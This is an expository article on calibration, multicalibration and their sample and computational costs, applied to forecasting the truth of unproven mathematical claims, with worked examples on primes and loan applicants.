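# Subgroup calibration as a standard for AI beliefs about uncertain and unproven claims

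## What is calibration, and why check it on subgroups?

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a forecaster states match how often the predicted events happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days they give a 30% chance of rain, about 80% of the days they give an 80% chance, and so on. Meteorologists have long judged forecasts this way, and machine-learning researchers now check the confidence of AI systems the same way.

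Subgroup calibration also requires the stated probabilities to match the frequencies within particular kinds of case, such as winter days or days that follow rain. Its best-known modern form, multicalibration, comes from research on algorithmic fairness and requires calibration within every group in a large collection at once. Subgroup calibration is a candidate standard for what AI systems believe about uncertain claims, including unproved mathematical statements.

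### How to score a forecaster

A single outcome rarely shows whether a probability was right. Foster and Vohra (2011) begin their survey, *Calibration*, by asking whether a forecast of a 25% chance of rain was wrong if it rained. Calibration avoids this problem by judging many forecasts together. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, the statistician Philip Dawid (1982) describes taking all the days on which the forecast was close to some value, finding the proportion on which it rained, and plotting that proportion against the forecast. A calibrated forecaster's plot follows the diagonal. This method doesn't require knowing the "true" probability of rain on any given day, which Dawid doubted anyone could determine.

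Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the plot into one number. Write f for the forecast and y for the outcome, with y = 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Then

ECE = Σ_v Pr[f = v] · |v − E[y | f = v]|

Calibration error is the average gap between each stated probability v and the fraction of claims given that probability that are true, weighted by how often the forecaster uses v. If a system gives many different probabilities, testers usually sort them into bins first.

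The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, E[(f − y)²]. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. In the draft textbook *Uncertain*, the computer scientist Aaron Roth shows that the Brier score splits into a calibration part and a remainder called refinement error. Replacing each stated value with the frequency observed at that value removes the calibration part. Suppose a forecaster assigns 50% to each of 100 claims, of which 70 are true. The Brier score is 0.25, and the gap between the forecast and the observed frequency is 0.20. Assigning 70% to every claim would remove the gap and lower the score by 0.20², or 0.04, to 0.21.

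The repaired forecaster still cannot tell true claims from false ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures that ability. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. A forecaster who gives every claim the same probability scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, a forecaster who gives 2% to every true claim and 1% to every false one has a perfect score but is very badly calibrated. A forecaster can also be calibrated without ranking claims at all. As Dawid noted, someone who quotes the long-run rate of rain every day is calibrated, but the forecast doesn't tell the public whether rain is more likely tomorrow than on any other day.

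### Right overall, wrong in each half

Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to each of 100 mathematical claims, and 70 of them are true. The expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But 45 of the 50 algebra claims are true (90%), and only 25 of the 50 combinatorics claims are (50%). The forecaster was 20 points too low on algebra and 20 points too high on combinatorics, and the two errors cancelled.

| Forecaster | ECE | Error in algebra | Error in combinatorics | Brier score | AUROC |
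|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.20 | 40 points | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Always 70% | 0 | 20 points | 20 points | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% for algebra, 50% for combinatorics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 100% for true claims, 0% for false | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A critic can correct the forecaster who always says 70% using only the subject label and a record of how earlier claims in each subject turned out. The correction also improves accuracy. Roth proves that shifting every forecast in a group by the group's average error lowers the Brier score by the group's share of all cases times the square of that error. Here, correcting each half lowers the score by 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02, so correcting both lowers it from 0.21 to 0.17.

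Errors of this kind matter to anyone who acts on only some of the forecasts. Höltgen (2024), in *Practical foundations for probability*, defends calibration on practical grounds, arguing that if a finite set of predictions is calibrated, a decision-maker can anticipate the spread of payoffs from a policy. But the calibrated set has to be the one the policy uses. A mathematician who relies only on the combinatorics claims would expect 35 of the 50 to hold, but only 25 would.

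Claims can be divided in many ways besides by subject. Combinatorics has its own branches, and each further division may expose another error. But as Roth points out, if the groups include every possible subset, only a perfect model passes. For claims that are already true or false, a perfect model gives 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood, so this standard is useless for a reasoner who does not know the answers. The collection of groups therefore needs a limit. The true claims in combinatorics form a subset too, but nobody can pick them out without settling the claims. The most important limit here is computational, and it admits only groups whose members an efficient procedure can identify.

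### Probabilities for claims that are already true or false

Unlike tomorrow's weather, whether a mathematical claim is true already follows from known axioms. Someone may still be unsure of it because they have not done the computation or found the proof. This is called logical uncertainty, and standard probability theory does not allow for it.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, illustrate the problem using the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, because in logic any statement implies a true one. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the same argument applied to its negation gives the claim probability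 0. Every theorem therefore has probability 1, even if nobody has proved it yet. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. On this theory, a 70% forecast for an unproved theorem is an error, however good the evidence.

Mathematicians hold such intermediate opinions anyway. In 2017 Garrabrant and colleagues could cite the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, as an unproved claim with considerable evidence for it. It no longer fits that description, because a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude announced a proof on 20 November 2026, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). A probability for the hypothesis would have been useful only before that date, when nobody could check it against the answer.

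Some experts have put numbers on such opinions. In 2018 the complexity theorist Ryan Williams published a table of his personal probabilities. *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, by Seto (脊戸), reproduces it. Williams gave 80% to P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. He gave 70% to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, and 25% to a stronger version of it. The strong version implies the ordinary one, which implies P ≠ NP. A claim cannot be more probable than one it implies, and Williams's numbers are consistent with this rule. Consistency with the axioms of probability is called coherence.

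In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which also refuted the strong version, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). As in the rain puzzle, this one refutation can't show whether 70% was a mistake. Coherence can't show it either, because many incompatible sets of probabilities are coherent.

The 70% can be read as a betting price. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a share that pays $1 if the claim is true, so a reasoner who gives the claim 50% will buy or sell the share for 50 cents. The 70% can also be read as a frequency among similar claims. They suggest that, for large n, a good reasoner gives about 10% to "the nth digit of π is a 7", provided there is no efficient way to guess the digits. Each such claim is either true or false, but about one in ten of them should be true.

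The frequency reading leaves open which claims count as similar. Dawid (2014) partly answers this in *On Individual Risk* by treating a probability as relative to an "information base", meaning whatever the forecaster takes into account. Even in a deterministic world, where enough information would allow perfect forecasts, a forecaster with less information should usually give intermediate probabilities. In the example of the 100 claims, 70% is right for someone who cannot see the subjects, while 90% and 50% are right for someone who can.

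This account does not quite fit mathematics. A reasoner who knows the axioms already has, in a sense, all the information there is, and lacks only the computation. So a 70% chance for an unproved claim makes sense only if we specify a limit on computing along with the information base.

### Dawid's test sets

The idea of testing a forecaster on chosen subsets is decades older than multicalibration. Dawid's 1982 paper concerns a coherent Bayesian, someone whose probabilities obey the axioms of probability and who updates them on each new observation. Every day this person forecasts an event for the next day. A tester decides whether to include each day in a test set, and may use anything known the evening before, including the forecast. The tester may not use the outcome, because selecting only the dry days would make any forecaster who had given rain a chance on those days look too confident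 of rain.

After k days, let p_k be the proportion of selected days on which the event happened, and π_k the average forecast for those days. Dawid proved that if the test set grows without limit, p_k − π_k tends to zero with probability one, where the probability is the forecaster's own. The proof uses the fact that the forecaster's expected error for the next day is zero, given everything known the evening before. Selecting days based on that knowledge therefore can't give the errors a predictable direction, and they average out over a long run.

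If the tester selects the days with forecasts near 30%, the theorem yields ordinary calibration. Other selections, such as the Tuesdays that follow two days of rain, give stricter tests. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid imagines a place where wet and dry days alternate and a forecaster who always says 50%. The forecaster is calibrated overall, but on odd-numbered days it always rains and the forecast is still 50%. These sets of days play the same role as algebra and combinatorics did above.

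The theorem describes what a coherent forecaster expects, which may be far from what happens. Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, observed that a person who is certain of rain on every odd-numbered day and of none on even-numbered days is coherent. Those forecasts would soon be wrong. Dawid was uneasy about his own result because coherence requires forecasters to give probability zero to long-run miscalibration, though no sensible forecaster is sure of being calibrated. If 80% of daily temperatures came out above the forecaster's stated medians, a coherent forecaster would have to attribute it to chance.

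Dawid concluded that people should hold their own probabilities as tentatively as they would a statistical system's output, and revise them after a clear failure, even though revising them this way is incoherent. He saw no such dilemma for the statistical system itself. His example was a medical diagnosis program, whose users never thought it infallible and could modify or discard it once its predictions didn't match what happened. It is easy to take the same attitude toward an AI system, and doing so gives the outside test priority over the system's own coherence.

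In 1985 Dawid extended the idea to computable selection rules, which a computer program could carry out. *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (Belot 2013) defines a forecaster as computably calibrated on a sequence of outcomes if, for every computable rule that picks out infinitely many days, the average error on those days tends to zero. Every Bayesian forecaster gives probability zero to failing this test.

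*Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (Dawid, 1985) also shows that any two sequences of forecasts for the same events must come to agree if both meet Dawid's criterion. Suppose two computable forecasters both meet it, but the first's forecast is at least five percentage points higher than the second's on infinitely many days. A program can run both forecasters and pick out those days in advance. In the long run, the observed frequency on those days would have to match both forecasters' averages, which is impossible because the averages stay at least five points apart. Dawid therefore regarded the agreed values as objectively correct forecasts for that sequence of events, relative to the information used. The agreement holds only in the limit, so it does not determine the probability of any single event.

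The result also doesn't show how to find such forecasts, and no method can guarantee them. Oakes (1985) proved that no forecasting system is calibrated on every possible sequence. Belot illustrates this with an adversary who controls the weather and makes it snow on every day when the forecast chance of snow is below 50%, and on no other day. The forecaster then fails a simple calibration test on each of these two groups of days.

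Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, gave the first method that achieves calibration against any sequence. The forecaster chooses partly at random, so an adversary cannot know the forecast in advance. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra (2003), in *Calibration with Many Checking Rules*, constructed a scheme that works for any countable collection of test subsequences. But V’yugin (2008), in *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences*, found that the universal guarantee fails if the tests include all computationally efficient rules based on past outcomes and forecasts. A workable standard therefore has to specify how much computation the tests may use.

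Under such a limit, a critic of the forecaster tries to find a group of claims on which the forecasts are wrong on average, without knowing which claims are true. Sorting by subject was enough to do this for the forecaster who said 70% to everything. A better reasoner might pass every such test and still be wrong about many individual claims. Should we trust a reasoner whose errors no efficient test can predict?

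## What does multicalibration require, and how is it achieved?

The modern version of the idea that a forecaster should pass every efficient test comes from research on algorithmic discrimination. *Multicalibration* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a lender that trains a model to predict which applicants will repay a loan. Members of one protected community are poorer on average than other applicants and repay less often. The model can do well overall by distinguishing finely among majority applicants while giving everyone in the community the same low probability of repaying.

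Suppose 1,000 people from the community apply, 300 of them would repay, and the model gives every applicant a 30% chance of repaying. The model is calibrated for the community. But 250 of the applicants have held a steady job for years, and 200 of those 250 (80%) would repay. A lender who approves only applicants the model puts above 50% rejects all 250.

Checking calibration separately by race or gender misses this error, because it harms a smaller group within one of these groups. Requiring calibration on every possible subset is too strict, because only a perfect predictor would pass. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine an auditor who waits for the outcomes and then finds a set of people who did better than predicted. The learning algorithm may have missed signs that these people would do well, or they may have just been lucky. The researchers propose that a predictor should be calibrated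 on every set that someone could have picked out efficiently from the data at hand, and that nobody can expect more.

Groups must be chosen without knowing the outcome, just as Dawid's tester could not use the outcome to select days. A longer version of the paper, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues' *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), gives the example of a mayor who complains that her rainy city's sunny days got a gloomier forecast than the sunny days of a drier city. She is right, but nobody could have picked out those days in advance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also limited the computation that can be used to identify a group.

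The limit is adjustable, and a richer collection of groups gives a stronger guarantee. The groups might be all those defined by a combination of four attributes, by a small decision tree, or by a circuit of polynomial size. They may overlap, and they need not involve race or gender.

### One formula for three requirements

Write x for a case, with f(x) for its forecast and y for its outcome as before. A test function w gives each case a weight that may depend on x and on the forecast, but not on the outcome. The predictor passes the test if

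E[w · (y − f)] ≈ 0

where E is the average over the population of cases. Multiaccuracy, calibration and multicalibration differ only in the weights they allow.

| Requirement | w = 1 for these cases, 0 for the rest | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy | Members of group S | All applicants with steady jobs |
| Calibration | Cases with forecast v | All applicants given 30% |
| Multicalibration | Members of S with forecast v | Applicants with steady jobs given 30% |

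A cell is a group combined with a forecast level. If the 1,000 applicants are the whole population, the cell in the last row holds a quarter of them. Its forecasts are 50 percentage points too low, so its weighted error is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, and the model fails.

Multiaccuracy alone allows forecasts to differ between people who have the same chance of repaying. Suppose everyone in a group has a 50% chance, and a model gives 100% to an arbitrary half of them and 0% to the others. The average forecast is right, but the individual forecasts are wrong. Calibration rules this out, because only half of those given 100% repay. But a calibrated model can still miss a real difference between two halves of a group, as with the 70% forecast for algebra and combinatorics. Multicalibration rules this out too, provided one of the halves is in the collection. It also implies multiaccuracy, because a group's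 total error is the sum of its errors at each forecast level.

### Tolerances and small groups

No one can demand zero error from a predictor learned from limited data, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow a tolerance α. A predictor is α-calibrated on a group if the true rate at each forecast level v is within α of v, after excluding at most a fraction α of the group. It is α-multicalibrated if this holds for every group in the collection.

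The part set aside covers cells with too few members to judge. The version the algorithm uses divides the scale from 0 to 1 into intervals of width λ and ignores any cell that holds less than a fraction αλ of its group. There are 1/λ intervals, so the ignored cells together hold at most a fraction α of the group. For example, if α and λ are both 0.1, it ignores cells with under 1% of a group's members, and these cells hold at most 10% of the group in total. Each group must also contain at least a share γ of the whole population.

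This tolerance applies to the average error within a cell. If it applied to the cell's contribution to the overall error, a predictor could pass by spreading its forecasts over many slightly different values, making each cell too small to exceed the tolerance. Later papers often use this weaker requirement because it simplifies the mathematics. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (Gopalan, Kim and colleagues, 2022) requires only that E[w · (y − f)] lie within α of zero. With α = 0.01, a cell holding half the population may be off by 2 percentage points, while a cell holding 2% may be off by 50. Roth also loosens the requirement for smaller groups, at the rate at which estimates from data become less precise. So "multicalibrated to within 0.01" can allow quite different errors, especially for the small groups that multicalibration is supposed to protect.

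### Patching

The method for achieving multicalibration is simple. It repeatedly finds a cell where the forecast is wrong and corrects it.

1. Start with any predictor. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues start by giving everyone 50%.
2. For each group and forecast level, compare the forecast with the true rate in that cell.
3. If a large enough cell has a gap above the tolerance, change the forecast for its members to the true rate. Leave all other forecasts alone.
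4. Go back to step 2. Stop when no such cell remains.

The procedure stops only when no cell fails, so the predictor it ends with is multicalibrated. But it isn't obvious that it ever stops. Groups overlap, so a patch for one can make the forecasts for another worse, and the procedure might cycle forever.

The Brier score shows that it can't. Take a cell that holds a share μ of the population, with forecast v and true rate r. Within the cell the average of y is r, so changing the forecast from v to r lowers the mean squared error by

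E[(v − y)² − (r − y)²] = v² − r² − 2(v − r)r = (v − r)²

Predictions outside the cell don't change, so the predictor's overall Brier score falls by μ(v − r)², the mass of the cell times the squared gap. The procedure therefore never returns to an earlier predictor.

The patching also can't go on forever, because each patch lowers the score by a minimum amount. If every patched cell holds at least a share β of the population and has a gap of at least α, that minimum is βα². A predictor that always gives 50% starts with a score of 0.25, and the score can't fall below zero, so there can be at most 0.25/(βα²) patches. With the minimum sizes above, β is αλγ. If α, λ and γ are all 0.1, the limit is 25,000 patches. This worst-case limit doesn't depend on the number of groups, though searching more groups for a bad cell takes longer.

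The proof is incomplete because each patch can introduce a new forecast value, which divides the groups into more and smaller cells, and correcting a smaller cell lowers the score by less. Roth solves this by rounding every forecast to a fixed grid, such as whole percentages. Rounding to a grid with spacing 1/m moves a patched forecast by at most 1/(2m), which reduces the improvement by at most μ/(4m²). On a fine enough grid, each patch still lowers the score by at least a fixed amount.

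Patches can also repair an existing model, since they lower the Brier score. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that patching any predictor to α-multicalibration adds less than 6α to its squared error, and that any large change made by patching is an improvement. Many fairness requirements, by contrast, reduce accuracy. The patched model is the original followed by a list of corrections, each of the form "if the case is in this group and the current forecast is near this value, add this amount". Such a predictor is not much more complex than the rules that define the groups, even if the true probabilities follow no simple pattern.

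The procedure needs the true rates, which in practice it estimates from a sample with known outcomes. The sample has to be large enough for the corrections to hold for new cases.

### Is n prime?

The same procedure works on a mathematical question, such as whether each whole number from 1 to 100 is prime. There are 25 primes in that range, so a predictor that gives each number a 25% chance of being prime is calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The groups in this example are the even numbers, the odd numbers and the multiples of 3.

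| Patch | Cell | Numbers in cell | Primes in cell | Change in forecast | Brier score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Even numbers at 0.25 | 50 | 1 | 0.25 to 0.02 | 0.1611 |
| 2 | Odd numbers at 0.25 | 50 | 24 | 0.25 to 0.48 | 0.1346 |
| 3 | Multiples of 3 at 0.48 | 17 | 1 | 0.48 to 1/17 (about 0.06) | 0.1044 |
| 4 | Odd numbers at 0.48 | 33 | 23 | 0.48 to 23/33 (about 0.70) | 0.0889 |

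The second patch makes the forecasts for odd numbers exactly right on average. The third corrects the 17 odd multiples of 3, of which only 3 itself is prime. But this leaves the other 33 odd numbers at 0.48, when 23 of them are prime. The forecasts for odd numbers are therefore miscalibrated again, and the fourth patch corrects those 33. Each patch lowers the Brier score, the third by 0.17 × 0.42² ≈ 0.030 and the fourth by 0.33 × 0.22² ≈ 0.016.

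The one remaining gap is among the 16 even multiples of 3, which have a forecast of 2% although none of them is prime. With a tolerance of, say, 5 points, the procedure stops here.

Adding more groups makes the predictor sharper. Of the 33 numbers now at 0.70, seven are multiples of 5, and only 5 itself is prime. Four more are multiples of 7, and only 7 is prime. After patches for these cells and for the remaining odd numbers, 22 numbers share a forecast of 21/22, and all of them except 1 are prime. The Brier score falls to about 0.045. Every composite number up to 100 is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, so these few groups contain nearly all the information needed to find the primes.

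For larger numbers, a short list of divisors would leave much more uncertainty. But fast algorithms can recognise primes exactly, so a collection of every group that a polynomial-time computation can identify would include the set of primes. A predictor could then pass only by giving almost every prime a forecast near 1 and almost every other number a forecast near 0. It could give intermediate probabilities to many numbers only if the tests were too weak to distinguish primes from other numbers.

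The patching procedure works the same way for numbers as for people. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues assume that each person has some true probability of repaying a loan, but they assume nothing about what those probabilities are. They may all be 0 or 1, as the true probability that a given number is prime always is. The proof that patching stops uses only the average outcome in each cell, so it applies whether that average is the fraction of loans repaid or the fraction of numbers that are prime.

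But the guarantee depends on the population. The constant forecast of 25%, calibrated on the first hundred numbers, would be 9 points too high for the numbers from 1,001 to 1,100, because only 16 of them are prime. A lender has the same problem when a new kind of applicant arrives. The lender also needs repayment records to patch its forecasts, and anyone patching forecasts about mathematics likewise needs a sample of claims whose answers are already known.

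### Between multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Multiaccuracy is easier to achieve than multicalibration. A multiaccuracy patch adds the same amount to every forecast in a group, regardless of the forecast's value, so the order of the patches makes no difference. Roth shows that a single least-squares fit, with one adjustable number per group, can replace the whole series of patches.

The primes show how much this can miss. Fitting one number each for the even numbers, the odd numbers and the multiples of 3 gives these forecasts:

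| Numbers | How many | Share that are prime | Multiaccurate forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, not multiples of 3 | 34 | 3% | 13% |
| Even multiples of 3 | 16 | 0% | −21% |
| Odd, not multiples of 3 | 33 | 70% | 60% |
| Odd multiples of 3 | 17 | 6% | 26% |

The average error in each of the three groups is zero, as multiaccuracy requires, but one forecast is a negative probability. The forecast for odd multiples of 3 is 20 points too high, and the negative forecast cancels that error in the average for all multiples of 3.

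Gopalan and colleagues describe a ladder of requirements between multiaccuracy and multicalibration. Each requirement uses the groups as before but multiplies the weight by a function of the forecast. At degree k, the test functions for a group S are

w = f(x)^j if x is in S, and 0 otherwise, for j = 0, 1, …, k − 1

Degree 1 uses only the power f⁰ = 1, which gives multiaccuracy. Degree 2 adds the test E[f · (y − f)] ≈ 0 within each group, which gives more weight to errors in high forecasts. Higher degrees add higher powers of f. Smooth multicalibration is stricter than all of these and allows any weight that changes gradually with the forecast. Full multicalibration is the strictest version, because its weights can switch from 0 to 1 at the edge of an interval and so isolate a single forecast level.

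The step from degree 1 to degree 2 matters most, because it limits overconfidence. In an example from Gopalan and colleagues, half of a population has a 70% chance of some outcome and the other half has a 30% chance. A predictor gives 100% to the first half and 0% to the second. If the only group is the whole population, this predictor is multiaccurate, since the average forecast and the average outcome are both 50%. But it fails the degree-2 test, which weights each error by the forecast. The second half has a forecast of 0 and contributes nothing, so the weighted average error is 0.5 × 1 × (0.7 − 1) = −0.15.

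The limit on overconfidence has a short proof. Let f be the forecast and p the true probability in each case. If a group passes the degree-2 test exactly, then E[f²] = E[f · p] within it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E[f · p] is at most √(E[f²] · E[p²]), so E[f²] ≤ E[p²]. The averages of f and p also match, so the forecasts can't vary more than the true probabilities do. If everyone in a group has the same true probability, they must all get the same forecast.

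For mathematical claims, this result places no limit on overconfidence if p is 0 or 1 for every claim. E[p²] then equals E[p], so any forecasts between 0 and 1 with the right average satisfy the inequality. The limit becomes useful if p is instead the share of true claims among those that look alike to the forecaster, such as claims about odd multiples of 3. The proof still works because f takes the same value for all such claims.

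Degree-2 multicalibration also guarantees that forecasts and outcomes aren't negatively correlated within any group. Multiaccuracy doesn't guarantee this. Gopalan and colleagues construct a case where an ordinary least-squares fit is multiaccurate, but its forecasts within one group are negatively correlated with the outcomes.

A version of patching works for every level of the ladder. Suppose the weights lie between 0 and 1 and a test finds E[w · (y − f)] above α. Adding αw to the forecasts lowers the Brier score by

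2α · E[w · (y − f)] − α² · E[w²] ≥ 2α² − α² = α²

If the test finds an error below −α, subtracting αw does the same. If a correction pushes a forecast outside the range from 0 to 1, moving it back to the nearest end only improves the score. So at most 1/α² corrections are possible, whichever weights the tests use.

The lower levels need less data, especially when a question has many possible answers, and they are less sensitive to tiny changes in the forecasts. For example, if half of a set of claims are true and a predictor gives every claim 50%, it is perfectly calibrated. If it instead gives the true claims 51% and the false ones 49%, its forecasts are slightly more accurate, but its calibration error jumps from zero to 49 points, because everything given 51% is true and everything given 49% is false. The error measured by the low-degree and smooth tests changes only slightly, because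 their weights are nearly the same at 49% and 51%.

But the low levels can miss large errors in the middle of the scale. Suppose a forecaster gives 25% to a third of a set of claims, 50% to another third and 75% to the rest, and the shares that turn out true are 35%, 30% and 85%. The errors are +10, −20 and +10 points. They cancel in the degree-1 test and also in the degree-2 test, which weights them by the forecast, since 25 × 10 − 50 × 20 + 75 × 10 = 0. The degree-3 test gives an error of only about 0.004, which is well within most tolerances.

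## How much data and computation does it take?

Patching works for any collection of groups, but each round checks every group at every forecast level, so the running time of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' procedure grows in proportion to the number of groups. The data it needs grows only with the logarithm of that number, so with a large collection of groups, the search becomes impractical long before the data runs short. For example, 100 yes-or-no attributes give about 63 million groups defined by the values of four attributes, but the natural logarithm of 63 million is only about 18.

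The results below assume a fixed population. The learner receives a random sample of labelled cases, meaning cases with known outcomes, and new cases come from the same population. Forecasting a sequence in which each case may depend on earlier ones has different bounds.

### Searching for errors without checking every group

A learner can look for a rule that correlates with the forecaster's errors instead of checking groups one by one. For the 1,000 loan applicants who all received a 30% forecast, the error y − f is +0.7 for each of the 300 who would repay and −0.3 for each of the other 700. If a rule scores each applicant +1 for having a steady job and −1 for not having one, the average of score times error is 0.25. That average would be about zero if the score were unrelated to repayment, so the correlation shows that the model underrates applicants with steady jobs.

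Computer scientists call this task weak agnostic learning. The learner receives cases with labels between −1 and 1. If some rule in a given collection has a correlation above ρ with the labels, the learner must return a rule with a correlation above a smaller threshold τ. "Agnostic" means no rule has to fit the labels perfectly, and "weak" means the learner doesn't have to find the best rule. The learner may return a rule from outside the collection.

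Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that multicalibration is as hard as weak agnostic learning, up to polynomial factors in the tolerance and the minimum group size. They did this by showing how to turn a method for either task into a method for the other.

An algorithm can use a weak agnostic learner to achieve multicalibration. It first corrects the average forecast at each level, then labels the cases at one level with their errors and all other cases with 0. If a large enough group is badly calibrated at that level, its membership rule correlates with the labels, so the learner must return some rule h. Shifting the forecasts slightly in the direction of h lowers the Brier score, even if h isn't one of the listed groups. As with patching, the score can fall only a limited number of times.

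A multicalibrated predictor trained on the labels yields a weak agnostic learner. If the labels in some group average well above zero, the predictions in that group must too, so the sign of the prediction correlates with the labels. Multicalibration is therefore at least as hard computationally as weak agnostic learning.

### When the groups are all small circuits

Any efficient yes-or-no test can run as a small circuit. A forecaster that is multicalibrated for all small circuits would therefore come close to the ideal, which is that no efficient test can predict its errors.

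Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that such a forecaster exists. If circuits of size s can identify the groups, and each group holds at least a share γ of the population, then some circuit of size O(s/α⁴γ) is α-multicalibrated. The amount of data needed is manageable because it grows with the logarithm of the number of circuits of size s, which grows only slightly faster than s. But checking every circuit takes exponential time, and cryptography gives a strong reason to doubt that a fast method exists.

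Anyone with the secret key to a pseudorandom function can compute it quickly, but its outputs look like coin flips to any efficient algorithm without the key. Suppose the outcomes to forecast are the outputs of such a function. A small circuit with the key built in picks out exactly the cases with outcome 1. Those cases are one of the groups, so a multicalibrated predictor must give nearly all of them a forecast near 100%. An efficient learner without the key can't do better on new cases than a forecast of about 50%. So if pseudorandom functions exist, no efficient algorithm can achieve multicalibration for all small circuits, even though a small multicalibrated predictor exists.

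Developers therefore have to use a narrower collection, such as small decision trees, or search the large one with a method that may miss errors. Even if a neural network trained to find errors finds none, there may still be a small circuit that can find some.

### The number of labelled cases

Researchers did not settle how much data multicalibration needs until 2026. To measure error, they usually take each group, multiply its calibration gap at each forecast level by the share of the whole population that is in the group and receives that forecast, and add up the results. The multicalibration error is the largest total for any group, and the tolerance ε is the largest error allowed. Like the looser tolerances described earlier, this one allows large calibration gaps in small groups.

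Calibration alone, to within a tolerance ε, takes about 1/ε² cases, because the learner can estimate the overall rate and forecast it for everyone. Adding a fixed number of groups doesn't change this dependence on ε, because k groups divide the population into at most 2^k blocks, and the learner can forecast the observed rate in each. But *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that about 1/ε³ cases are necessary if the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks, even if it grows only as a power of log(1/ε).

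The proof uses a population with about 1/ε kinds of case, each with a higher true rate than the last. It constructs a small set of overlapping groups for which any predictor with a low multicalibration error must estimate nearly every rate accurately. Estimating the rate for one kind to within ε takes about 1/ε² cases of that kind, so estimating all the rates takes about 1/ε³ cases.

Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, give a method that matches this limit. For |G| groups it needs about

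(1/ε + log |G|) / ε²

cases. The table leaves out constants and smaller logarithmic factors, so it shows how the requirement grows and should not be used to plan a sample.

| Tolerance ε | Calibration only | 20 groups | 1 million groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1,300 | 2,400 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 9,200 | 13,500 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1.03 million | 1.14 million |

Greater precision (a smaller ε) raises the number of cases needed much more than adding groups does. Going from 20 groups to a million increases the requirement by about half at ε = 0.05 and by only a tenth at ε = 0.01. These requirements are much lower than that of the original 2018 algorithm, which needs about 1/ε⁷ cases by the same measure, or 10 million at ε = 0.1.

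Earlier methods that reached the 1/ε³ rate produced forecasts partly at random, so the same question could get different answers. Noarov and Roth show that fixing the random choices in advance can make the forecasts miscalibrated. For example, a predictor might face one false claim and one true claim that come up equally often. It gives the false claim a probability of 1/3 two-thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise, and does the reverse for the true claim. It is perfectly calibrated, since a third of its 1/3 answers concern the true claim. But if it always gives each claim the same one of these two answers, its calibration error is at least 1/6. Noarov and Roth's method avoids the problem by keeping the forecast for each case that recurs in the sample within a range around that case's observed rate, and the range is narrower for cases that recur more often.

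A weaker requirement, calibrated multiaccuracy, needs less data. It requires calibration over the whole population and zero average error in each group. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, show that it takes about log |G|/ε² + 1/ε^2.5 cases with randomised forecasts. At ε = 0.01, the last term is 100,000, compared with 1 million for full multicalibration. If each case must get a fixed forecast, the last term becomes (log |G|)^(1/3)/ε^(8/3), and a direct implementation of their method can take exponential time.

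The weaker requirement can miss errors that cancel both within each subject and across subjects. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to half the algebra claims and 20% to the rest, and 70% of the first group and 30% of the second are true. The forecaster splits an equal number of combinatorics claims the same way, but there 90% of the first group and 10% of the second are true. The forecaster is calibrated overall and has no average error in either subject, yet both forecasts are off by 10 points in each subject.

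### Groups too numerous to list

The method with the best rate still goes through the groups one by one. In *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, Okoroafor (2026) studies a learner that instead has a fast search tool, called an empirical risk minimisation (ERM) oracle. Given a list of cases with positive and negative weights, the tool returns the group that best matches the signs of the weights. Nobody has a fast version of this tool for a collection like all small circuits.

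Okoroafor measures the richness of a collection by its VC dimension d, the largest number of cases that the groups can split in every possible way. With the search tool, about d/ε³ cases are enough, compared with 1/ε³ + d/ε² for a learner that can go through the collection directly. At ε = 0.05 and d = 400, that is 3.2 million cases compared with 168,000, again ignoring constant factors. When d is at least about 1/ε, no learner that uses the tool a reasonable number of times can avoid needing the extra cases.

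Checking someone else's predictor can be harder than training a good one. The multicalibration error counts gaps in both directions, so an auditor must find a group and also work out, for each forecast level, whether the forecasts for that group are too high or too low. Trying every combination of directions takes 1,024 searches for 10 levels and more than 10³⁰ for 100. Okoroafor proves, under a standard assumption, that for some collections of groups no efficient algorithm can closely approximate the error, even with a fast search tool. An auditor can avoid this problem by searching for the worst group at each level separately. This takes only two searches per level, but it sets a stricter standard and requires more data.

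### Did any of these limits rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis?

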